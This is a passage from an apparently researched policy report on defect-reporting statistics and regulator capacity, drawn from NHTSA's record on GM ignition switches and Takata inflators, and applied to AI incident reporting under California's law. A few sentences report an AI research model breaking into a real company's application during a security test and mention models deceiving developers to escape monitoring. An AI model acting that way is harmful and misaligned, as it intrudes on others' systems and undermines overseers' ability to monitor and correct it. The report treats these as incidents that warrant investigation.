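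That case is the only one the page lists as similar. Later in July the AI Incident Database recorded that a research model from Anthropic, another leading AI company, had broken into a real company's application during a security test. The database can group repeat events as "variants" of a known incident only if they involve the same AI system, so break-ins by two companies' models get separate records. This is reasonable for separate events, but someone has to connect them. In this instance the quickest way is to search the titles for "evaluation", which appears in both.

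## How many reports it takes to show a defect

Once someone has grouped the reports of a fault, an analyst has to decide whether there are too many of them. Every popular car gets some complaints about its brakes or air bags, so a count means little until the analyst knows the base case, which is the number of reports expected for a car without a defect.

### What a sound product would produce

The expected number depends on three things:

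expected reports = exposure × event rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how much people use the product, measured for example by vehicles on the road or miles driven. The event rate is how often the event happens per unit of exposure. The reporting rate is the share of those events that people report. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) sets out a model of this kind for medicines and illustrates it with an invented painkiller. A million treatments led to 5,000 cases of bleeding in the stomach or gut, a rate of 0.5 per cent. People reported 8 per cent of these cases, so the regulator's database held 400 reports.

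A real regulator would see only the 400 reports and could not tell from them whether the bleeding was common but seldom reported or rare but nearly always reported. The number of reports can be far below the number of cases. By mid-August 2010 the Finnish authorities had one report of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in a child or teenager who had received the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. Researchers later found 46 cases among the 688,566 people of that age who had been vaccinated, so about 2 per cent of the cases had been reported.

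Caster and colleagues showed that reports can still set limits on a risk. The one report gives a lower limit of one case. For an upper limit they used narcolepsy's share of all reports on the vaccine, one in 177. If one in 177 vaccinated people had developed narcolepsy, there would have been about 3,900 cases. The one-in-177 limit needs no exposure figure, but it assumes that people report narcolepsy at least as readily as other side effects. The true number lay between the limits, but a range from 1 to 3,900 is too wide to guide many decisions.

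Exposure is easier to estimate for cars, but NHTSA's figures are rough. The agency divides complaints by the number of vehicles produced, including those since scrapped, so its rates can be far too low for older products. If only 27,000 of the 250,000 Japanese-made tyres in Bridgestone/Firestone's recall were still in use, a rate based on production would have been about a ninth of the rate based on tyres in use. NHTSA also found in its 2023 study that the model names in makers' production figures do not always match those in complaints and field reports, which makes rates harder to calculate.

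Analysts can avoid some of these problems by comparing a product with similar ones, as NHTSA's air bag investigator did with the Cobalt in 2007. The comparison can mislead if the similar products are also defective, or if people report faults in them more or less often. For example, several carmakers bought Takata's inflators, so comparing their models could have made a shared defect look normal.

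### A worked example

Suppose that comparable cars each produce 10 reports of some fault per quarter, and that a defect raises the number to 15 in one model. Reports do not arrive evenly, so a sound car will sometimes produce 15 by chance. The usual way to calculate how often is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of receiving exactly k reports is:

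P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 10, a sound model gets 15 or more reports in about one quarter in twelve, so an alarm set at 15 would go off too often. Setting it at 19 cuts false alarms to 0.7 per cent of quarters, but the alarm would then catch the defective model in only 18 per cent of quarters. It would detect larger increases more reliably, catching a doubling of reports in 62 per cent of quarters and a tripling in about 99 per cent.

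Pooling several quarters helps because chance variation grows more slowly than the total. The table assumes that the defect was present throughout and sets each alarm to keep false alarms below 1 per cent. The last column shows the results if makers report only 40 per cent of events, roughly Honda's rate.

| Quarters pooled | Expected from a sound model | Expected from the defective model | Alarm at | Chance of catching the defect | Chance at a 40% reporting rate |
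|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 56 | 71% | 30% |
| 8 | 80 | 120 | 103 | 95% | 58% |

The last column assumes that every maker under-reports to the same degree and that the analyst lowers the alarms to match. In a single quarter, each sound model would then have 4 reports and the defective one 6, with the alarm at 10. The problem is much worse if only the defective model's maker under-reports. The defective model would then have 6 reports and each rival 10, so the most dangerous car in the group would look like the safest.

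Inconsistent coding has a similar effect. If the reports are spread evenly over three codes, a sound model produces about 3.3 under each code and the defective one produces 5. To keep false alarms across the three codes at 0.7 per cent, the analyst has to set each alarm at 10 reports, which cuts the chance of catching the defect in a given quarter from 18 to 9 per cent. Codes that are too broad can reduce the chance even more. If the five extra reports fall into a category that normally holds 100, such as all electrical faults, the chance of catching the defect is about 3 per cent.

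Pooling also takes time. An analyst who wanted a full year of counts for 2025 had to wait until 3 March 2026, NHTSA's deadline for the last quarter, when the earliest events were fourteen months old. With two years of data, the earliest events would be 26 months old. Half of the eight senior screeners at NHTSA told the DOT Office of Inspector General that they were less likely to rely on early warning data because it arrived so late. In 2023 NHTSA proposed monthly filing of incident records, which would remove some of the delay, but an analyst would still have to wait for enough events to happen.

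Drug companies make the same calculation with real reports. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that about 30,000 patients had taken when cases of a dangerous blood-clotting disorder appeared. The disorder affects about 4 people in 100,000, so chance would explain roughly one case. Doctors had confirmed five, and the probability of at least that many by chance was 0.005. The paper also suggests repeating the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. This is a useful check on a reassuring result, but used alone it would make many harmless drugs look dangerous, because a single report would count as ten.

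### Thousands of tests at once

A false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent produces many false alarms when a regulator has to watch every model and every code. Suppose it tracks 1,000 combinations of model and model year under 24 codes, or 24,000 counts, and that each behaves like the example above. Chance alone would set off about 170 alarms every quarter. If 50 of the counts reflected a real defect of the size in the example, about 9 of them would also set off alarms, so only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

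The regulator could raise the alarm threshold to 26 reports, which would cut false alarms to fewer than one every two quarters. But the chance of catching any particular defect would drop to 0.6 per cent. No threshold avoids this trade-off. To do better, the regulator needs more reports, narrower groups of similar reports, or staff to investigate alarms and discard false ones.

In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues applied a statistical test to more than 2 million complaints that owners sent to NHTSA. For each vehicle and component, they compared the past year's complaints with a baseline for that component. They flagged an event when the test score stayed high for 180 days and the number of complaints averaged at least three.

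The method flagged 19 of the 24 models in GM's ignition switch recalls before GM recalled them, on average 7.4 years earlier. It flagged the Cobalt in June 2006 from only 29 complaints in a year, fifteen months before a screener at NHTSA proposed investigating the car's air bag failures. This is good evidence that the complaints contained a usable signal when GM was treating the stalls as a nuisance.

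It is much weaker evidence that the method would have led NHTSA to the switch. Jones and colleagues knew what they were looking for and selected electrical-system events whose summaries mentioned "ignition", some of which described broader electrical trouble that may have had nothing to do with the switch. The method also flagged 15,490 events, about 530 a year since 1996, and many never led to a recall. Some of these may be real defects that nobody acted on rather than false alarms, but nobody knows what proportion, so nobody can say how much work it would have taken to find the Cobalt in the list.

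### NHTSA's tests

NHTSA introduced its own statistical tests between 2006 and 2009. Besides the text filter for field reports, the auditors listed four:

- Crow-AMSAA trend analysis, a method from reliability engineering, fits a curve to the running total of failures, N(t) = λt^β. If β is above 1, failures are arriving faster and faster. If it is below 1, they are slowing down.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vehicle lies from the average on several counts at once, allowing for the way those counts normally move together. A model with many warranty claims and few complaints may stand out even if neither number is extreme, because the two usually rise together.
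- The auditors called another test only a "probability measure". Presumably it scored how unlikely a count was.
- Logistic regression, which NHTSA used on death and injury data, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several characteristics.

The auditors asked statisticians at universities and research institutes to review these tests. The statisticians thought it sound to use several tests together but found a basic flaw in how NHTSA applied them. The agency did not consistently set out a base case, meaning a model of what the counts would look like without a defect. Its tests could rank vehicles from most to least unusual, but the scores did not show whether the top-ranked vehicles were more unusual than chance would produce.

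NHTSA had also rarely checked whether the tests worked. The standard check is out-of-sample testing, in which analysts develop a test on part of the data and see whether its warnings hold up in the rest. The agency had done this for only one of its tests on counts, and only when it first introduced that test. The only outside review, by the Volpe Center in 2008, reached no conclusion about the tests' effectiveness because concerns about burdening NHTSA and the manufacturers had limited its scope. The auditors recommended that NHTSA work out which scores were statistically significant, repeat the out-of-sample checks periodically and bring in outside experts.

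Jones and colleagues doubt several studies that claim to predict recalls accurately, because the studies split their data at random. If a program is trained on a random half of the complaints, its training data includes some from after the recall, which a regulator trying to predict the recall would not have had. A fair test would train the program on complaints from earlier years and test it on later ones.

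Even a well-calibrated test gives false alarms if the counts measure the wrong thing. Carmakers must count repairs under service campaigns as warranty claims, even on vehicles where nothing has failed. NHTSA reported in 2023 that these campaigns often set off its test for unusual trends. The resulting spike in claims shows only that many owners accepted the repair, and it may hide a real rise in failures. NHTSA proposed leaving these repairs out of the counts.

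By then the agency had concluded that counts were the least useful part of the system. In March 2025 the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), complained that the agency was nevertheless seeking to extend the collection of counts unchanged. Carmakers would save money if the duty ended, but their complaint has merit. Without a base case and follow-up, collecting more counts would mainly produce more alarms that nobody can interpret.

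### Comparing shares instead of rates

Drug regulators often do not know how many people have taken a medicine, so they compare shares of reports. The method is called disproportionality analysis. If 2 per cent of the reports on one drug mention liver damage, and only 1 per cent of the reports on all other drugs do, the drug deserves a closer look. The calculation uses four numbers, here applied to cars:

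| | Air bag complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| One model | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other models | c = 990 | d = 98,010 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)], which here is 2% / 1% = 2. The reporting odds ratio, (a × d) / (b × c), is 2.02. A common rule flags a combination if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the odds ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* applies this rule to a pair of cancer drugs. In the example, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.2, so the rule would flag the model.

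The method still often misses modest increases. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* tested both ratios in simulations. For a side effect that normally affects 1 patient in 2,000, both detected a rise to 1.5 times the normal rate 23.6 per cent of the time and a rise to 2.5 times the normal rate 80.2 per cent of the time, with false alarms in about 3 per cent of cases. They did better with more common side effects.

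Comparing shares of complaints can also hide a real defect or raise a false alarm. Suppose a scandal about another model brings in 2,000 more air bag complaints. The share for all other models rises to about 3 per cent, and the first model's ratio falls from 2 to 0.7, although its air bags are as dangerous as before. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect, called masking, among drugs. It also describes a well-known false alarm. Early analyses found unexpectedly many reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for high cholesterol, but the US drug regulator and later studies of patients found no increased risk.

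Hammad, Naylor and colleagues mainly argue that disproportionality can suggest a question but cannot establish a risk. They work for the drug maker Takeda and so have an interest in discouraging alarming papers about medicines, but their main point follows from the arithmetic. A ratio of 2 may mean that the air bags fail twice as often, or that owners have half as many other complaints.

### Counting AI incidents

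Each part of the formula is harder to fill in for AI. Developers seldom publish how many tasks their models carry out, so outsiders cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate. If reported incidents triple in a year while use grows fourfold, the rate falls by a quarter, but the public sees only the tripling. Published totals would not be enough, because a million short questions to a chatbot are not the same exposure as a million long tasks by an agent with access to a company's network. A useful figure would count the tasks in which the failure could have happened, just as crashes measure an air bag's exposure better than miles do.

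There is also no agreed way to count events. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread across many deployments. The choice affects the statistics because copies of a model share the same flaws, and one faulty update or widely shared trick can set off hundreds of failures in a day. Those failures are not independent, so the Poisson calculation would greatly overstate how surprising they are. Counting each cause or burst of failures once is safer, although somebody then has to work out which failures belong together.

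Reporting rates also change with publicity. Caster and colleagues stopped counting Pandemrix reports in August 2010 because media attention can sharply increase reporting. Publicity probably increased complaints about cars too. Across all vehicles, the average number of complaints NHTSA received per working day rose 54 per cent, from 214 in 2013 to 329 in 2014, the year of GM's ignition switch recalls and of growing alarm about Takata. An increase of that size would by itself take a car model with no defect from 10 reports to 15, the same rise that the defect caused in the worked example. AI databases rely on news coverage, so they are likely to be even more sensitive to publicity.

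Developers also replace their models within months. A regulator that needed eight quarters of reports to be confident of a 50 per cent increase would often have its answer only after the model was out of use. The next model might have the same flaw or a different one, so the earlier data would be only a rough baseline for judging it.

AI events can build up quickly, which partly makes up for this. Suppose a model carries out 10 million tasks a day and a flaw appears in one task per million. The flaw would cause 10 events a day, and in about twelve days it would match the 121 Takata ruptures that NHTSA knew of after fifteen years. Detection depends on the expected number of reports, and a developer that logs and searches its own systems could collect enough in a week. A state agency that learned of only one event in a hundred would receive one report every ten days. The developer is therefore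 much better placed to do the statistics, and a regulator will probably learn more from the developer's rates and methods than from a few separate reports.

### When one report is enough

Statistics are unnecessary when a sound product would almost never produce the event. If it would do so only once in a hundred years of reporting, a single report in a year is already surprising. Severity matters too, because more people may die while regulators wait for further cases. NHTSA's scoring accounts for both severity and frequency, so a few serious events can outrank many trivial ones.

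Medicine has rules for judging a single case. The strongest evidence is a positive rechallenge, in which a patient's symptoms stop when the drug is withdrawn and return when it is taken again. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues say that such a case may serve as a sentinel for the rest if the diagnosis is certain and nothing else explains the symptoms.

The Takata rupture in Alabama in 2004 met part of this standard. A sound inflator does not fire metal at the driver, so there was no normal rate to compare the rupture with. Takata and Honda nevertheless treated it as an anomaly. This one rupture justified finding the inflator and testing others like it, but not recalling millions of cars, because it could not show how many inflators were dangerous or which ones.

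Some AI events belong in the same class. There is no acceptable background rate for models breaking into real companies' networks or deceiving their developers to escape monitoring. One reliable record of such an event should be enough to start an investigation, if someone has checked that the model acted as described and that no person directed it to. California already treats a single instance of some deception of this kind as a reportable critical safety incident, even if no one has been hurt.

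A single case can also reveal more about an AI model than about a car. One Cobalt might have had a badly fitted switch that no other Cobalt shared, but copies of a model are identical. A developer can also run the same task many times, which is close to a rechallenge. If the behaviour returns, the developer has proof that the flaw is real and an estimate of how often it occurs. If it does not return in 1,000 attempts, the true rate on that task is probably below about 3 in 1,000, which is only modest reassurance if users give the model that task thousands of times a day.

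## Whether the regulator can analyse what it receives

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation has to look into the alarms that any test for defects produces. In 2015 the DOT Office of Inspector General counted 41 people there: 13 who screened incoming data, 20 who investigated and 8 who oversaw recalls. Together they were responsible for 265 million vehicles.

### One screener and 330 complaints a day

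Four of the 41 handled the early warning reports: two analysts, a statistician and an engineer. The staff who interpreted the statistical test results told the auditors they had no training or background in statistics, so presumably the statistician ran the tests and others read the results.

The office relied mainly on owners' complaints, which had reached nearly 78,000 a year by 2014. All of them, about 330 each working day, were read by one employee who also spent half the day on other duties, leaving roughly 45 seconds for each. The employee passed about 10 per cent to the eight senior screeners and set aside the rest, which nobody routinely checked again.

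The first screener had no written guidance. He forwarded most complaints about seat belts and about air bags that had failed to inflate, gave priority to failures that came without warning, and ranked engines, transmissions and bodywork lower. These are reasonable rules for someone with little time, but they would tend to separate the two symptoms of GM's ignition fault, because he would forward the air bag complaints without many of the stalls. That may partly explain why he forwarded only 3 per cent of the complaints about the recalled GM cars.

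Each senior screener had a specialism, but some lacked the relevant knowledge. Three who reviewed air bag incidents had no training in air bags. In 2008, the year after the Cobalt proposal failed, a screener hired to review child seats moved to air bags with no engineering or automotive background.

Staff who wanted to keep a mechanic's certificate current had to do so in their own time and usually at their own expense. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016), the office budgeted about $170 per person for training and related travel in 2015, compared with about $4,500 at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

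Supervisors did little to make up for this. The head of the screening division described his oversight of the first screener as "minimal". In the last quarter of 2013, screeners recorded no reason for 57 per cent of the complaints they dismissed, so a wrong judgement was unlikely to be noticed.

### What it took to open an investigation

A screener who suspected a defect wrote a proposal. The heads of the investigating divisions could accept it, decline it or send it to the Defects Assessment Panel, the group that had considered the Cobalt in 2007. They had two weeks to decide but did not treat the limit as binding. The panel was supposed to meet every month but met five times in the nine months the auditors reviewed. It put off a decision on one steering failure for more than a year, even though the investigating division wanted to go ahead.

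The people in charge also disagreed about what a proposal had to show:

- NHTSA's lawyers said that to force a recall, the agency had to show that a problem was severe, and then either that it was frequent or what caused it.
- The head of the screening division wanted severity, frequency and cause before he would propose an investigation.
- The director of the office thought the cause was unnecessary and wanted screeners to concentrate on the danger.
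- The heads of two investigating divisions cared more about a pattern of failures than about the cause.

The screeners' supervisor took the strictest view, that a cause had to be found before an investigation could open. This was the wrong order, because finding a cause usually takes the maker's own records, which the screening division seldom demanded before an investigation opened. The lawyers said the division could demand them at that stage, but three screeners did not know this. Requiring a cause can also reward a confident wrong answer, as when Takata blamed a faulty wafer press.

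Screeners therefore tried to do the engineering themselves. One froze a brake component to see how ice would affect it. Another smelled no exhaust in a car, but investigators later measured enough carbon monoxide in it to cause headaches and nausea.

The office preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70 per cent of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in one. In June 2013 it turned down a proposal to investigate failing headlamps, backed by some 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow. With only 20 investigators it had to be selective, and one division head feared that too many fruitless investigations would damage its credibility with manufacturers. But missing a defect can lead to deaths, which is worse than wasting staff time, so an office meant to give early warning should probably accept a lower success rate.

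Screeners learned to avoid proposing issues they expected the office to reject. One told the auditors that he used his "gut feeling" to judge the office's "appetite" for an issue. Three were reluctant to propose anything that resembled a rejected case. In 2012 a screener proposed investigating rust that could make a car's wheels collapse. The screener who relied on his gut feeling said that officials objected because the cars were old, and that he then hesitated to forward similar complaints about older vehicles. At the time, Takata's inflators were becoming more dangerous as they aged.

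In 2013 screeners proposed 56 investigations of cars and other light vehicles. The office did not investigate 32 of them, and for 18 of those it recorded no reason. It listed rejected proposals as "monitored" but kept no record of who was monitoring them. Screeners said that after a rejection it took more and more incidents to reopen a case, and one compared resubmitting a proposal to "beating a dead horse".

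### NHTSA's defence and its promises

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also defended its record, saying that over the previous decade the office had conducted 1,060 investigations, which led to 1,889 recalls of more than 129 million vehicles and items of equipment. In that time, eight screeners, four early warning analysts and 16 investigators had received about 1.6 million records, or about 5,800 per person each year. These figures are good evidence of a heavy workload, but they don't show how many defects the office missed or how late it found the others.

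NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, told a Senate hearing that the agency's budget was 23 per cent lower, after inflation, than ten years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog's warning*. Senator Claire McCaskill answered that she would not vote for more money until she saw "meaningful progress" in how the office worked. Both had a point, because more money could have paid for a second person to read complaints but would not have settled what evidence an investigation needed.

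NHTSA had set out two staffing options in a workforce plan. One would add 92 staff for $23.64 million and the other 380 staff for $89 million, as Automotive Fleet reported. According to Gardner Web's *NHTSA Wants to Boost Safety Probe Staff Eightfold*, the smaller increase would let the office cope with its existing workload, but the office would still only react to problems. The larger one would let it look for problems, for example by searching crash and warranty data and examining defects in factories.

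NHTSA's record gave reason to doubt that new procedures would change much. In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that NHTSA had adequately carried out three of the ten sets of actions it had promised after an audit in 2011. It had applied six inconsistently and had never put the tenth, a training plan, into effect. Investigators had used a new checklist for documents in only 4 of 42 investigations. In most cases NHTSA had written a procedure but had made no one responsible for checking that staff followed it.

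The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) told the Senate that NHTSA had completed 12 of the 17 newer recommendations by November 2016. Several addressed what had gone wrong in the Cobalt case. If a screener monitoring a problem left the agency, the division head now had to reassign the task. Investigators had six weeks to decide on a proposal before it automatically went onto the panel's next agenda. Staff also had to compare early warning reports with other safety data every quarter, which might expose omissions like Honda's.

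Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the early warning data. NHTSA had concluded that the data could not support any standard for deciding which test scores were statistically significant, and the auditors wanted to see its reasons. If NHTSA was right, no analyst could have overcome the limits of the counts with better statistics.

### Whether investigations became faster

In 2016 NHTSA began to reorganise the office. It merged screening with investigation and set up divisions that would each follow a case from start to finish, according to NHTSA's *Advancing Safety by Addressing Defects and Raising Awareness*. The divisions specialise in particular manufacturers and suppliers instead of vehicle systems. This should make a defect like the Cobalt's easier to find, since one team would see both the stalls and the air bag failures. A defect in a part that many carmakers buy,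 like Takata's inflator, could be harder to spot unless the supplier's division notices it.

In 2018 the DOT Office of Inspector General audited NHTSA's monitoring of recalls, a later stage than investigations. It returned to investigations in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). The main divisions had grown from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021. That increase of 34 was a little over a third of the smaller increase in the workforce plan.

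The office was taking complaints more seriously. It received 75,267 in 2019 and judged that 32,482 of them, or 43 per cent, needed a closer look, compared with about 10 per cent in 2014. But the extra staff did not lead to more investigations or faster ones. NHTSA's target for a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, was 120 days. The audits of 2016 and 2023 checked three groups of investigations against the office's targets:

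| When the investigations opened | What the auditors sampled | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 to December 2013 | 32 preliminary evaluations | 24 (75%) |
| 2018 and 2019 | 27 investigations of five kinds | 26 (96%) |
| 2021 | 8 investigations of three kinds | 7 (88%) |

The samples are small and mix different kinds of investigation, but they show no sign of improvement. Preliminary evaluations in the 2018–19 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, and those from 2021 for 296. The 2021 average is lower mainly because less time had passed. It must eventually rise, because half of the 2021 investigations were still open when the auditors did their analysis.

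The office was also opening fewer cases than before the GM recall. It opened 66 preliminary evaluations in the 21 months to December 2013, or about 38 a year, compared with about 17 a year from 2018 to 2021.

Staff blamed the delays on a surge in correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers, layers of approval and the time it took to word refusals of the public's petitions tactfully. The office took 695 days to deny one petition, although the legal limit was 120. Its computer systems added to the problem. The GAO (2016), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called for milestones for giving the office new data-mining tools and training staff to use them. The 2023 audit found investigators still working across several systems that could not share data. One investigator said the office had meant to use one set of databases for six months but had kept it for nearly six years.

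Some dangerous problems never reached a stage that had a deadline. Of the 182 possible defects the office had listed in September 2021, 41 per cent had no priority score. The auditors followed ten with the highest scores. More than eight months later the office was still reviewing five of them, including three it had rated "red", its most serious category. The average age of the issues was 771 days.

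In another case, the office decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act after their discussions. Four months later, the manufacturer could not remember discussing the problem and had done nothing.

NHTSA replied that missing paperwork and missed internal targets did not show that its safety work was inadequate. It often persuades manufacturers to recall vehicles before it opens an investigation, and it may keep a case open after a recall to check that the repair works. There were 966 recalls in 2019, so the small number of investigations understates what the office achieves, and some of the long averages may reflect careful follow-up. But none of this explains why "red" problems waited for months with no investigation. NHTSA accepted most of the auditors' 12 recommendations. It refused to adopt a set procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, but said it would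 record the outcomes.

### The cuts of 2025

NHTSA had about 800 employees at the start of 2025 and laid off 4 per cent of them in February. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (Shepardson, 2025) reported a spokesperson's statement that the agency was still considerably larger than before it grew by 30 per cent under President Biden. By the summer it was due to shrink from 772 people to 555 (Ford Authority, 2025). *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (Legis1, 2026) put the number at 554 in January 2026, 30 per cent below the 2024 peak. That is fewer than before the growth under Biden, when the agency would have had about 615 employees if growth of 30 per cent brought it to 800. Congress then gave it $23 million less for 2026 than the administration had requested, and the request was already a cut of 6.8 per cent.

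These figures cover the whole agency, including people who write safety standards, so they do not show how many investigators left. The office opened only one investigation in the administration's first two months, but it opened 28 from mid-March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *Open for Business*. That suggests the cuts had not stopped it from working. But opening an investigation takes much less work than finishing one, and the office already struggled to finish them.

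Outside scrutiny of the Office of Defects Investigation may also be getting weaker. Most of what the public knows about the office comes from inspector general audits, and the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024 (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The change at the DOT's inspector general may differ from this average.

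### Who reads the AI reports

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects the reports that the state's 2025 AI law requires. It runs an online portal where frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can use it too. The largest developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

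Cal OES does not give staff numbers or a count of reports received on that page. The law requires it to publish an annual summary of incidents, but only from 2027. The page names the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that security specialists handle the reports. They would be well placed to judge a break-in by an AI agent, but perhaps less able to judge a case in which a model deceived its developer during testing.

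Cal OES has gained some AI expertise. A researcher who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, now works there. According to the guide, the sorting of incident reports is a choice California still has to make, and such early choices will probably shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. This would keep a large number of complaints from crowding out the developers' reports. But outsiders, such as State Farm's researcher and the Wisconsin trooper, supplied some of the best evidence about car defects, and Cal OES could miss similar warnings if it doesn't read the public's reports.

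The law also gives Cal OES no express power to demand a developer's records. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but an analyst who wanted to see a model's logs would probably have to ask for them. Other bodies have different combinations of powers and skills:

- **The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, to evaluate the models itself and to fine companies that refuse.
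- **New York** has given the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The state's law does not take effect until January 2027, so the office has no record to judge. Singer and colleagues say that California's law has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.
- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation**, in the Department of Commerce, was set up to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has relevant technical skills, but that role gives it no power to compel anyone to report.

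The EU has the strongest powers of these, but NHTSA also had strong powers and seldom used them to check what carmakers sent. Total staff numbers would not show whether any of these bodies could analyse the reports they receive, because NHTSA had several hundred staff when four of them worked on early warning data.

An AI regulator will probably receive far fewer reports, at least from developers, than the 330 complaints a day that NHTSA received. It may therefore need only a small staff, but its members will have to know enough to question a developer's explanation more closely than NHTSA questioned Takata's in 2010.

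## Crash reporting for self-driving and driver-assistance systems

NHTSA already requires incident reports on one kind of AI, the software that drives cars. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, first issued in June 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which this software was driving at the time or shortly before. NHTSA wrote its early warning reporting rules two decades earlier, so the order also shows what the agency did differently on its second attempt.

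### Who reports, and when

The order covers two kinds of software. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in certain places or conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to carmakers, suppliers of driving software and equipment, and companies that run self-driving fleets. NHTSA named 106 of them as of May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the harm and on the kind of system:

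| Result of the crash | Self-driving | Driver-assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
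| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, a word NHTSA defined far more broadly here than in its early warning rules. Notice can come from any source in any form, such as a telephone call or a news story, and the company must report whether or not it has verified the facts. Most of the claims missing from Honda's early warning reports were left out because Honda read the same word narrowly. Under this order, both the customers' calls and the police reports that Honda had asked for would have counted as notice.

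Companies also file a separate record for each crash, with a written account of what happened, instead of adding it to a quarterly total. NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that early warning reports could not replace these records because they do not identify cars with automated systems, they cover deaths and injuries only if someone blames a defect, and they come too late for investigators to examine the crash.

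### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an earlier amendment that gave companies five days to report less serious ones. The 2025 version of the order allows five days for both. It also no longer requires reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed vehicle, or of minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car. Usually only one company now has to report each crash, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly statement saying so.

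NHTSA ended the one-day deadline mainly because its own staff often did not follow up for several days. Companies had complained that they needed people on call at weekends to meet a deadline that made little difference. The agency added that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway, which is a reasonable argument if companies are candid in those conversations. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

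The order had looked likely to disappear. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters story that one of the incoming administration's transition teams had recommended scrapping it. The group was relieved that NHTSA had kept the order, but said the changes did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting crash reports for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it had received were in favour, but many proposed changes. NHTSA rejected all the changes for the time being, including requirements for near-miss reports, mileage figures and independent checks on what companies write (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

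### What the data can show

NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports a year on driver-assistance systems and 5,400 on self-driving ones. That is about 37 each working day, compared with 330 owner complaints a day in 2014, so staff could plausibly read every report. The agency publishes the reports every month, with the company's name, the model and the circumstances of the crash.

Tesla has filed most of the driver-assistance reports and Waymo most of the self-driving ones, but these counts do not show whose cars are more dangerous. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns against comparing companies, partly because they do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, nobody can turn the counts into crash rates.

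Another reason is that companies report only the crashes they know about. Many self-driving cars belong to closely monitored fleets, so their operators learn of nearly every crash. Driver-assistance systems are mostly in private cars, and some of those cars send little or no data to the maker. The maker may never hear of a crash, or may hear of it weeks later from an owner who may not mention that the system was on. A maker whose cars send back more data will therefore look more dangerous than its rivals.

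The records also have gaps and errors. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Outsiders need these items to find software faults. A company has no duty to investigate a crash further after reporting it, so a record can stay incomplete. Some crashes appear more than once because companies file updates or because two companies report the same event, and NHTSA can fail to match these reports if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Companies also sometimes filed self-driving crashes as driver-assistance crashes, and vice versa.

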